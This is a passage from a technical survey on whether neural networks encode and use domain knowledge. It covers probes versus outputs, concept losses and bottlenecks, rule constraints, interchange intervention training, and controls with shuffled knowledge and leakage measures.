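Better autoencoders have produced better results in radiology. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, steered three models that write chest X-ray reports. Their autoencoders had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at a time. They switched off candidate features one by one and counted the clinical errors in the reports. They then removed the harmful features, strengthened the helpful ones, and added only the resulting change to the activations. The three models' combined quality scores, out of 100, rose from 31.5 to 33.2, from 33.3 to 35.7 and from 25.0 to 29.2. These gains are modest, and 40% of the score comes from the automatic measure used to choose the features, but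 they show that this kind of steering can improve a medical model's output.

Basu and colleagues conclude that the ability to read a model's internal state doesn't guarantee the ability to correct its errors, and that regulators should ask for evidence of both. This conclusion holds even if the gap is much smaller than 53 points, because none of their interventions fixed more than a quarter of the misses without losing about half of the correct detections. Two models and one task are too little evidence for their broader suggestion that the limits of steering may be fundamental. They also propose using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review. This wouldn't require the model to have any domain knowledge, but the monitor would have to work on real messages.

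### Gaps in other tasks

The gap between probe and output sometimes almost disappears when researchers score both with the same metric. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) asked four models whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were correct. They used AUROC to score both a probe and the probability each model assigned to "yes". The probe scored 0.04 and 0.05 higher on the two smaller models and tied on Llama-3-8B. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the triage study, the two scores were within 0.01.

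The same probes lost 0.12 on questions from one other collection and 0.21 on another, where they scored between 0.52 and 0.60. They lost less when the writing style or the medical specialty changed. A triage probe that did well within one source would therefore need testing on another before anyone relied on it.

Worked examples can still leave a gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs, though they nearly closed it for Villuri and colleagues' small model. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a user's request requires outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or an action that changes something. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three judgments right for 94.0% of 920 requests. When the model classified the requests itself after seeing four examples, it was right for 68.0%.

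Classifiers trained on the text alone closed most of this 26-point gap. They scored between 83% and 86%, so the model's activations added 8 to 11 points. The activations added more on a separate set of requests with misleading wording, where probes on four models beat the best text classifier by about 20 to 24 points.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a probe on a one-billion-parameter model found passages with parallel rhetorical structure with a mean average precision of 0.93 (1 is perfect), while prompting the same model scored 0.18. For analogies between stories, probing and prompting open models both gave about 0.35. Two larger commercial models reached 0.90 and 0.91 on the rhetorical task through prompting alone, so some models can express this knowledge in their answers, even if the small one doesn't.

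For multiple-choice questions, researchers can check each question for a gap between what the network encodes and what it outputs. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate. When the probes disagree and the first is right, the activations encode both the correct answer and the mistake the model is about to make.

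The comparison also depends on the number of answers sampled per question. Liu found that taking the most common of ten sampled answers raised accuracy on the medical questions by 7.4 points. With only one answer per question, this knowledge would have looked hidden, although the model output the correct answer most of the time.

The best evidence for a large gap comes from questions about facts. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected about 1,000 sampled answers to each of some 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then defined

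K = share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher

and calculated it for a probe and for several scores based on the model's output probabilities. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. The probability of writing each answer ranked three of them correctly, the probability of calling the answer true when asked ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

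The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap, because K depends only on how the answers to a question rank against one another. The probe did have the advantage of being trained on labelled answers to other questions, so a fairer comparison would use an output-based score fitted to the same labels. Such a score might narrow the gap, but it wouldn't change which answers the model produces. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

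## Training a network to use the knowledge

If a network doesn't use a concept it encodes, or never learned the concept, its developers can change how they train it. Dash and colleagues group the methods by whether they change the input, the loss or the architecture. The simplest method is to generate extra training examples from the knowledge. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, note that simulated examples usually cost less than human-labeled ones. But a network can train on these examples without learning the law behind them. Vafa and colleagues trained their orbit model on simulated orbits, and it still didn't use Newton's law to extrapolate.

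The other methods are more direct. They change what the hidden layers encode, the route from input to answer, or the answer itself.

### Adding a loss for each concept

Developers can attach a small output layer that predicts experts' concept labels from a hidden layer, and add its error to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ L_concept

The extra layer resembles a probe, but its errors also change the network's own weights. The weight λ sets how much the concept counts.

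In an invented example, a network predicts a patient's recovery time from two independent measurements, u and v, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Recovery time depends only on u. Doctors also use a concept c = (u + v)/√2, which the developers want the network to encode. The hidden layer has a single activation, h = u cos θ + v sin θ, and training sets the angle θ to minimize the recovery-time loss plus λ times the concept loss. If each loss is the share of variance left unexplained (1 − R²), the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = λ.

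| Weight λ | R² for recovery time | R² for the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.998 |

A weight of 0.01 on the concept loss changes almost nothing, while a weight of 10 gives a nearly perfect concept score but ruins the forecast. The two goals conflict because one activation has to serve both. With two activations, the network could store u and c separately, and both R² values could reach 1 at any positive weight. A large network should therefore lose little accuracy when a concept loss is added, unless the labels are wrong. Developers still need to try several weights and compare both scores on validation data, because the two losses often have different units and a weight that suits one task is a poor guide to the right weight for another.

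In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) used a concept loss to train MedCBR, a model for detecting breast cancer. They started from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A radiologist labelled the lesions in 1,875 ultrasound images for 15 concepts, such as spiculated (spiky) margins, which is about 28,000 judgements if each image has one lesion. The researchers also tested their method on mammograms and on photographs of 200 bird species.

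| Training | Ultrasound (AUROC) | Mammograms (AUROC) | Birds (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 0.935 | 0.824 | 85.7% |
| Concept loss | 0.936 | 0.832 | 82.3% |
| Concept loss and guideline reports | 0.942 | 0.840 | 86.1% |
| Bottleneck | 0.918 | 0.818 | 67.0% |
| Bottleneck and guideline reports | 0.920 | 0.831 | 72.9% |

The concept loss alone barely changed the ultrasound score and lowered the bird score by 3.4 percentage points. The full method did best on all three, but its medical gains of 0.007 and 0.016 are smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the model without concepts (0.012 and 0.025).

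A language model wrote the guideline reports, describing each training image using its concept labels, its diagnosis and the clinical guideline. An additional loss then trained the network to match images with their reports. This helped, but the improvement may have come from the reports giving the network the diagnosis in a second form, rather than from the guideline. Repeating the training with reports written without the guideline would show how much the guideline contributed.

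A concept loss makes knowledge decodable without making the network use it. MedCBR predicts the diagnosis directly from the image features, in parallel with the concepts, and a separate language model writes an explanation from both predictions. The explanation could cite spiculated margins even if they had no effect on the diagnosis. A concept loss also wouldn't fix the hypothetical chess network that encodes pins but doesn't use them, because a linear layer can already predict pins perfectly from its activations, so the loss would be zero from the start.

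### Forcing the answer through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model removes the parallel route. One part of the network predicts the concepts from the input, and another predicts the answer from the concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = q(ĉ)

Koh and colleagues named concept bottleneck models in 2020, though *CHOQOLATE* (2026) traces the idea to 2009 work on visual attributes. Training usually combines a task loss with a weighted concept loss. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) distinguishes soft bottlenecks, which pass on a graded score for each concept, from hard ones, which pass on only a yes or no. Graded scores can also carry information about the input beyond the concepts themselves, a problem called concept leakage.

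A hard bottleneck makes the concept layer necessary, because the input can affect the answer only through that layer. The bottleneck also limits accuracy. If 100 patients have identical concepts and 70 of them have pneumonia, the model must give all 100 the same answer and can be right about at most 70. In Harmanani and colleagues' tests, the bottleneck lowered accuracy only slightly on the medical images but by 18.7 points on birds. Telling 200 species apart probably requires details that the 112 bird concepts omit or that the network predicts poorly.

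However, the second part of the network can give a concept in the bottleneck a weight of zero, or use it in a way that an expert would reject.

The original design needs a label for every concept on every training image. Later versions avoid this labeling by having a language model list the concepts and a model such as CLIP score each image against them. Their success depends on how well the scoring model can recognize the field's concepts. In Harmanani and colleagues' comparison, one such version had a published accuracy of 74.3% on birds, better than the 67.0% of the bottleneck trained with labels. On ultrasound, its AUROC was only 0.600, compared with 0.918 for the bottleneck trained with labels.

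Automatic lists can also become very long. *AnyBottle* (2026) criticises bottlenecks that use thousands of concepts for tasks that need far fewer. It selects concepts by how much they reduce disagreement with a more opaque model, and uses fewer on inputs where the prediction is already confident. Short lists are easier to check, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found them more useful to people.

### A bottleneck with 368,294 concepts

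In *CLEAR*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a model for chest X-rays. According to *CLEAR*'s Hugging Face page, they trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 873,342 X-rays and their reports, so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. They also extracted 368,294 observations, such as "tiny left pleural effusion", from reports. The model scores how similar an X-ray is to each observation, then combines the scores using a language model's vectors for the observations. A linear classifier can make a diagnosis from the result.

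One test concerned enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest. *Peer Review File* (Nature Biomedical Engineering, 2026) reports that the observations that most influenced the classifier were all about atelectasis (partial lung collapse), which often accompanied enlarged cardiomediastinum in the training labels. The developers kept only the 49,167 observations relevant to the mediastinum and refitted the classifier, leaving the image encoder unchanged. The AUROC rose from 0.727 to 0.784. The developers presented this experiment in reply to a reviewer who had called the model's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable".

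The improvement is probably real, but the reported spread of 0.001 understates the uncertainty because it covers only variation from retraining the classifier. With 500 test patients, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of at least 0.02, although using the same patients before and after makes the estimate of the difference more precise.

The developers also report that only mediastinal observations influenced the new classifier, but they had removed all the others. The atelectasis signal may still be present. Each observation's score is a weighted sum of the image vector's 768 entries, after the vector is scaled to a standard length. The remaining 49,167 scores probably still determine all 768 entries, so a linear classifier could in principle reconstruct the signal. For the same reason, the full list of observations is a much weaker bottleneck than a few yes-or-no concepts. Keeping a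 random 49,167 observations instead would show whether the choice of concepts mattered. Testing the classifier on patients with atelectasis and a normal mediastinum would show whether it still used the shortcut.

Avoiding the misleading labels was simpler than correcting their effect afterwards, and it worked better. CheXzero, an earlier model without named concepts, scored 0.896 on the same finding when it compared X-rays with a text description. Training a classifier on the labels lowered the score to 0.728.

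On this test set, Han and colleagues' classifier did better than CheXzero's on nine of 13 findings, worse on three and equally well on one. The models also have different image encoders, so the comparison doesn't show what the concepts contributed.

### Shaping the geometry of a layer

Instead of restricting what passes through a layer, developers can control how the layer arranges it. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, assigns each concept to its own axis:

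z = QᵀW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector, and W rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. At intervals during training, the method chooses the rotation Q that gives examples of each concept the highest average value on their assigned axis. The method needs examples of each concept, but not concept labels for the whole training set. It makes concepts easier to find and to change separately, but the next layer can undo the rotation, so whitening doesn't ensure that the network uses the concepts.

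Whitening works poorly for concepts that usually occur together. In the invented set of 1,000 X-rays, consolidation and pneumonia have a correlation of 0.8, so two uncorrelated axes cannot match both concepts exactly. If the error is the same for both axes, each has a correlation of only 0.89 with its concept.

*Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes a lighter approach that fixes the position of a single concept. The experiment trained a small network to compress and reconstruct colours, with a loss that pulled red towards a chosen point. Pure red was labelled only half the time, but the other hues still settled into a colour wheel around it. Other losses pushed vivid colours towards a plane and all colours towards a sphere, so the anchor did not produce the wheel alone. Colours also have a natural geometry that most expert concepts lack, and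 the experiment did not establish how much the method reduces performance.

An ontology can also supply distances between concepts. The formula that a structural probe fits to a frozen network can serve as a training loss. The loss penalises any difference between the squared distance separating two diseases in the network's representation and the number of links between them in the tree. This requires a tree and examples of each disease. It can also erase useful differences, since two diseases that are equally close to a third in the tree may look quite different on a scan.

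People's judgements of similarity can replace the tree. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used a large collection of odd-one-out judgements, like those in Avitan and Golan's study. An accompanying article, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), explains that the collection has too few images to retrain a large vision model directly, because the model would quickly overfit and forget earlier skills. The researchers therefore fitted a small adapter to a frozen "teacher" model, used the teacher to judge millions of new sets of three images (triplets), and trained other models on its judgements.

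For each triplet, the teacher's similarities give a probability p that each of the three pairs is the most alike, and the student's give a probability q. The loss is

Σ p log(p/q)

summed over the three pairs. Most people shown a fox, a cat and a starfish pick the starfish as the odd one out, but many vision models pick the cat. Suppose that the teacher gives fox–cat a probability of 0.8 and each other pair 0.1, while the student gives fox–cat 0.3, fox–starfish 0.6 and cat–starfish 0.1. The loss is about 0.61, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. A second penalty keeps the student's weights close to their original values.

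On new triplets from broadly different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. The trained models matched the majority more often than one person matched the majority of the others (62%), which is possible because individuals often disagree with the majority.

The new arrangement also helped with other tasks. When the models had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that vision models often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of this improvement could come from imitating a capable teacher rather than from the human judgements. The right baseline for checking this is a student trained in the same way, but with a teacher that lacks the adapter.

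### Penalising the wrong explanation

A network may encode the right concepts in a sensible arrangement and still base its answer on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed an early remedy in 2017, which adds a penalty on the gradient:

L = L_task + λ Σ mᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)²

Experts set mᵢ to 1 for pixels that should not affect the diagnosis and 0 elsewhere. Training then reduces the effect of small changes to those pixels. Drawing these masks takes time. A network can also meet the requirement while still responding strongly to large changes, so covering those pixels completely might still change the diagnosis. The mask also doesn't specify how the network should use the rest of the image.

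Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, specify how the answer should depend on an input. For example, engineers expect the strength of concrete to grow with the logarithm of its age. To find a network's partial dependence at 28 days, one sets the age of every sample to 28 days, leaves the other ingredients alone and averages the predictions. The training loss is

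(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × average squared gap between the partial dependence and φ₀ ln(age) + φ₁

Training also estimates the constants φ₀ and φ₁, so experts only need to know the shape of the curve and don't have to label individual samples.

Claes and colleagues trained networks on 25, 50 or 100 concrete samples. The constraint reduced errors most with the fewest samples, and with enough samples, constrained and unconstrained networks had similar errors. It helped much more when the training samples were at most 15 days old and the test samples were older. Enforcing the curve at evenly spaced ages, including ages beyond 15 days, brought the error close to that of networks trained on all ages. Enforcing it only at the ages in the training data helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse. In one artificial problem, constrained networks trained on 50 samples were about as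 accurate as an unconstrained one trained on 300.

However, partial dependence is an average, so it can be correct even when the predictions for individual mixes are wrong. If every mix should gain 10 units of strength between two ages, a network that predicts a gain of 20 for half of the mixes and none for the others still has the right partial dependence. The method also doesn't constrain the hidden layers, so a correct curve doesn't show that the network encodes the logarithm of age.

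### Rules with adjustable strength

Some rules apply to the answer whatever the network has based it on. A double pendulum with friction can't gain energy, so a rule loss can penalise any predicted gain:

L_rule = max(0, predicted next energy − current energy)

If the energy is 7.40 now, a prediction of 7.45 has a penalty of 0.05 and a prediction of 7.35 has none. The rule loss needs no labels, because a program can calculate it from the input and the output.

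In a blog post on their method, Seo and Arik (2022) report that raising the rule's weight from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the share of predictions that obeyed the rule from 0.7 to 0.9. The prediction error didn't improve, and larger weights would make it worse. Predictions can obey the rule and still be wrong. For example, a network that always predicted a pendulum hanging at rest would never break the rule.

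Finding a good weight normally means training many networks. In 2021, Seo, Arık and colleagues, in *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations*, avoided this with DeepCTRL, which has one encoder for the data and another for the rule. A number α between 0 and 1 scales both their outputs and their losses:

L = α L_rule + ρ(1 − α) L_task

The constant ρ, the ratio of the two losses before training, prevents the larger loss from dominating. Training uses many random values of α, mostly close to 0 or 1, so that users can adjust the rule's strength later without retraining.

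Adjusting α matters when a rule holds only sometimes. Seo and Arik used the rule that higher blood pressure means a higher risk of heart disease. Increasing α steadily raised the error in a dataset where most patients didn't fit the rule, and steadily lowered it in one where most did. In two groups that were more mixed, an intermediate value was best. A hospital would need some labelled data from its own patients to find the right value.

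### Training the causal role

The most demanding method, interchange intervention training, turns the swap test into a training loss. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Researchers write a rule for how the variables should determine the answer and choose a place in the network for each variable. During training, they swap the activations at those places between many pairs of inputs, calculate the answer the rule gives for each swap, and adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to that answer.

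In the earlier gravity example, swapping in the second pair's distance should raise the force from 1 to 4. A network that still outputs 1 has a squared error of 9, even though its task loss on the original pair is zero.

Unlike the other methods, training with this loss favours a network in which the chosen activations carry the distance and affect the force as Newton's law requires. If the network calculates the force from a copy of the distance stored elsewhere, the swap has no effect and the loss stays high. A concept loss, by contrast, can be low as long as the distance can be decoded, even if the network doesn't use it.

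This training requires experts to supply a complete rule instead of a list of concepts. They can do this for gravity or for the legal moves in a game, but nobody can say exactly how a diagnosis should change when the consolidation in one X-ray is replaced with that from another. The guarantee also holds only for the range of swaps used in training. A network trained to exchange distances between 1 and 2 may fail at 10, so researchers need to check its interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs over a wider range.

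### Wrong knowledge and plentiful data

All these methods assume that the experts are right and have left out nothing important, but work on chess gives reason to doubt this. AlphaZero learned many human concepts without any concept labels, and Schut and colleagues extracted others that appeared to be new to top grandmasters. A strict bottleneck built from Stockfish's concepts might have kept AlphaZero from using these other concepts. Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions, and that similarity may vary between cultures.

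A mistaken belief can do lasting harm if its weight stays fixed. Suppose that the true slope of a relationship is 3, experts think it is 2, and the input has a variance of 1. If training minimises the average squared error plus λ(w − 2)², the fitted slope is

w = (3 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the slope is 2.5 on average, whether there are a hundred examples or a million. Setting λ to 10/n for n examples would give 2.5 with 10 examples and 2.99 with 1,000, so the data would gradually outweigh the experts' knowledge. Claes and colleagues found that their constraint tolerated errors in the assumed curve as long as it was reasonably close to the truth, and that even a vague curve helped outside the range of the data.

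With enough data, domain knowledge may be unnecessary even when it is correct. The advantage on concrete disappeared as the training set grew, and CLIP without concepts came close to MedCBR on every test. Developers who only want accurate predictions for familiar cases may do better spending their money on more examples than on concept labels.

More examples help less if they all share the same gap or bias. A network trained only on young concrete samples would have to extrapolate to predict the strength of old concrete, however many samples it had. After training on about 369,000 X-rays, CLEAR's classifier for an enlarged cardiomediastinum relied on atelectasis, and more X-rays with the same pattern of labels would have reinforced the shortcut.

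## Checking that training improved the use

Around 2019, several research groups tried to improve networks that answer questions about images by training them to rely on the regions people had marked as important. One such method, HINT, raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% on a test set whose common answers differ from those in the training set. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) replaced the human marks with random ones, and accuracy still rose to 48.1%.

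Both versions lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to between 72% and 74%. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss made the network rely less on which answers were common in training, which helped on this test set whichever regions the loss favoured. A loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training questions gave equally good test accuracy (48.9%). So a rise in task accuracy after adding knowledge doesn't show that the network uses that knowledge.

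A rise in the score that the training targeted isn't good evidence either, because a concept loss can raise a probe's score without making the network use the concept. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found a similar problem with losses that push a classifier's saliency maps onto the object in the image. These losses raised the share of saliency on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points when a shortcut from training stopped working.

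### Training on shuffled knowledge

The comparison to run has three versions of the same network: one trained without the knowledge, one with the true knowledge, and one with shuffled knowledge of the same form. Suppose they give these results:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No knowledge | 81% |
| Shuffled knowledge | 83% |
| True knowledge | 84% |

Adding the knowledge raised the score by three points, but adding false knowledge raised it by two, so only one point of the gain depends on the knowledge being correct. The other two may come from a side effect, such as less overfitting.

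Shuffling should change the content of the domain knowledge and preserve everything else. For concept labels, researchers can move each example's whole set of labels to another example, which preserves how common each concept is and how often concepts occur together. In medical data, a stricter version moves labels only between patients with the same diagnosis. If the true labels still do better than the shuffled ones, their advantage can't come from giving the network the diagnosis a second time. For an ontology, researchers can rewire the links between terms while keeping the number of links to each term the same.

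*Sparsity is All You Need* (Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 networks built around biological pathways with versions that have random connections. In a typical design, each hidden unit represents a pathway and receives input only from the genes in it. Random connections, with the same number per unit, did significantly better than the true ones in three networks, and the other 12 showed no significant difference. The benefit of these designs may therefore come from having few connections. Random pathways also did about as well at finding known disease genes. In one network, 21 of the 100 most important features were linked to tumours when the pathways were true, and 20 when they were random.

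In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested five methods that supply language models with facts about the things a text mentions, and found that random facts worked about as well as relevant ones. With one method, F1 at finding medical terms was 94.0 with relevant facts and 93.9 with random facts. The published score without any added facts was 92.5.

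Other kinds of knowledge pass the test. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) trained an agent to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, using a graph of facts such as "key opens door". When the graph determined which actions the agent could take, a score for how quickly it learned rose from 0.39 to 0.69. With a shuffled graph, the score was 0.34. In another version, the agent received a bonus for progress, as defined by the graph, and scored 0.65 with the true graph and 0.45 with a shuffled one. The second comparison is less informative because a shuffled graph mostly lacks the facts that trigger the bonus, so shuffling removes the bonus instead of rewarding the wrong steps. A better control would reward irrelevant steps equally often.

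Shuffled knowledge can also do harm, as it did when it restricted Syed's agent. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained a network to answer questions about artificial scenes, using marks that showed which objects mattered. On questions with an unfamiliar mix of answers, accuracy was 36.8% without the marks, 43.8% with true marks and 33.3% with random ones. The 10.5-point gap between true and random marks overstates the benefit, because the random marks lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. It is safer to compare true knowledge with the best-performing alternative. Here, that was a network trained with random parts of each scene hidden, which scored 39.1%. The true marks improved on it by 4.7 points, which is still a substantial gain.

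### How large a difference must be

Accuracy varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each version has n runs, the 95% interval for the difference between two versions is roughly

difference ± t · s · √(2/n)

where t is about 2.3 for five runs and 2.0 for 20. Suppose that s is 1 point in the invented example. With five runs of each version, the one-point advantage over shuffled knowledge has an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it could easily be noise. The three-point gain over no knowledge has an interval from 1.5 to 4.5 and is probably real. With 20 runs, the interval for the one-point advantage narrows to between 0.4 and 1.6. Researchers need about 17 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as s.

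Three runs are rarely enough. In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, a 2026 paper on a small model that imitates language-model agents, three runs with shuffled content differed by 2.3 points on one measure, while their average was only 0.2 points from the result with the true content.

Each shuffle is also random, so researchers should try several. Caranzano and colleagues made 30 shuffles for each of five networks and trained 20 times on each shuffle. The test set adds uncertainty too, and Ying and colleagues accounted for it by resampling the test questions as well as the training runs.

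A nonsignificant difference doesn't prove that the knowledge is useless. If the spreads that Fu and colleagues report are standard deviations over their five runs, the advantage of relevant facts over random ones lies between about −0.3 and 0.5 points. The relevant facts could therefore account for up to a third of the 1.5-point gain. Researchers should decide before training what the smallest gain worth having is, and check afterward whether the interval excludes it.

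### Concept leakage

Bottleneck models need an additional check for concept leakage, because their graded concept scores can carry information about the label beyond the concepts themselves.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used handwritten digits to show that concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but they removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true concept labels were always "no" and couldn't help to tell odd digits from even ones. A second network still predicted odd or even from the concept predictor's two scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The concept predictor was trained without the odd–even labels, but its scores varied with the shape of the digit, and the second network used that variation.

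Training the concepts and the answer together can make leakage worse. In another experiment, the label was 1 if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were present, but the bottleneck had only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, but half the time they disagree and the label depends on the missing concept. A model given only their true values can therefore reach at most 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached an AUROC of 0.999, so its two concept scores must also have carried information about the third concept.

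Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, made by dividing the images at random. Using 100 of these, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy when it received graded scores and 78% when it received yes-or-no labels. Good accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore weak evidence that its concepts matter, and a bottleneck of random concepts is a useful control.

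A common leakage score, given in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), compares each predicted concept ĉ with the true concept c:

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

I is the mutual information with the label y, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. If the label has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the true concept removes 0.20 bits while the predicted one removes 0.35, then the leakage is 0.15. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one, each from a single seed. A third design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its low score is not evidence in its favour.

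This score can also miss leakage because it examines one concept at a time. Two concept scores might each be unrelated to the label but determine it together. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids this by measuring how much all the graded scores add once the yes-or-no values are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Another test, from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label. It then predicts the label from the least relevant concepts, adding the others one by one. If the predicted concept values give better label predictions than the true values, they are leaking extra information about the label.

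Researchers can also replace the predicted concepts with their true values and see whether accuracy rises. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats a steady rise as a sign that a model uses its concepts and leaks little. Such a rise is good evidence of use, but leaky models can show it too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. With 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model with little leakage was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 extra activations without concept labels, trained partly to predict the species from the true concept values, was right 73.3% of the time, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers.

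Using the other activations is a reasonable way to build an accurate model, but the extra 25.7 points probably come from them, so the gain can't count as better use of the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the five largest weights for each species were mostly on the same concepts in both models, but 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. Fixing the extra activations at their averages and measuring accuracy again would show how accurate the model is with the concepts alone.

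### Dividing a gain among pieces of knowledge

Developers often add several pieces of knowledge at once and want to know what each contributed. *A Quantitative Perspective on Values of Domain Knowledge for Machine Learning* (Yang and Ren, 2020) measures each contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A piece's value is the gain from adding it, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added.

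Suppose accuracy is 70% with neither of two pieces, 76% with only the first, 74% with only the second and 78% with both. The first piece adds 6 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its value is the average, 5. The second piece adds 4 or 2, so its value is 3. These values add up to the total gain of 8 points, while the gains from adding each piece alone (6 and 4) add up to 10.

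With N pieces, the exact calculation needs 2ᴺ versions of the network. Yang and Ren suggest averaging over a random sample of orders when N is large. They had three pieces, so they trained all eight versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had labels for only 100 images, and the knowledge applied to the remaining 59,900. Together, the three pieces raised accuracy from 83.7% to 97.8%. The published accuracies give these values, in percentage points:

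| Knowledge | All correct | Last piece wrong for 10% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Each image shows exactly one digit | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Whether the digit is between 0 and 3 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Whether the digit is between 0 and 6 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The last piece was worth most even when it was wrong for a tenth of the images. It was worth more than the second piece, even though it carries slightly less information (0.88 bits per image against 0.97, if all digits are equally common). It may help more because it separates digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9. The last two pieces are partial labels for each image, so their high values don't mean a general rule about digits would help as much.

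A Shapley value also depends on the other pieces in the set. If a second piece repeats a first piece worth 6 points, each gets a value of 3. Because Yang and Ren's values divide up test accuracy, they don't show whether the network encodes a piece of knowledge or uses it, or whether a shuffled version would have had the same value. The formula works with other scores, so researchers could instead divide up the gain over shuffled knowledge or an improvement in interchange intervention accuracy.

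### Checks that the training did not target

Better use of knowledge should show up in tests that the training loss didn't include. One such test holds some concepts out of training. For example, developers who train a radiology model on 12 findings can probe it for three others before and after. If probe accuracy improves more than it does with training on shuffled labels, that suggests the training changed more than the 12 outputs it targeted. The three findings shouldn't be near-duplicates of the 12, or accuracy on them will improve automatically.

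If training used only a decoding loss, the most important test is an intervention. Researchers should find the concept direction separately in each version of the network, then apply the same swap or push, with random directions as a control. Suppose training raises a probe's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.95, but swapping the concept changes the diagnosis in 3% of pairs both before and after. The network encodes the concept better, but there is no sign that it uses the concept more. If the training loss included swaps, the test should also include a different kind of change, such as an edit to the input.

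Interventions can also measure how stable a network's answers are, which is different from how well it uses domain knowledge. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) found that training language models on facts made their answers harder to change by intervening. For a Llama model's newly correct answers, the average margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072. Training on false facts might make false answers equally stable, so this measure needs the shuffled control too.

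The third check is to test the network on data where the usual shortcut no longer works. Dembinsky and colleagues pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a clue to the type of clothing: a coloured square, a matching kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The clue was right for up to 95% of the training images but random in the test images. They also tested the networks on the clothing alone and on the clue alone, which shows directly what each network relies on.

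Training on copies of the images that showed only the clothing worked best, with average gains of up to 4.8 points. It helped most with squares and backgrounds, and less with tints, which also colour the clothing and so remain when the background is removed. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each loss by accuracy on the same test images, so these gains are probably somewhat too high. Choosing it on a separate validation set would avoid this.

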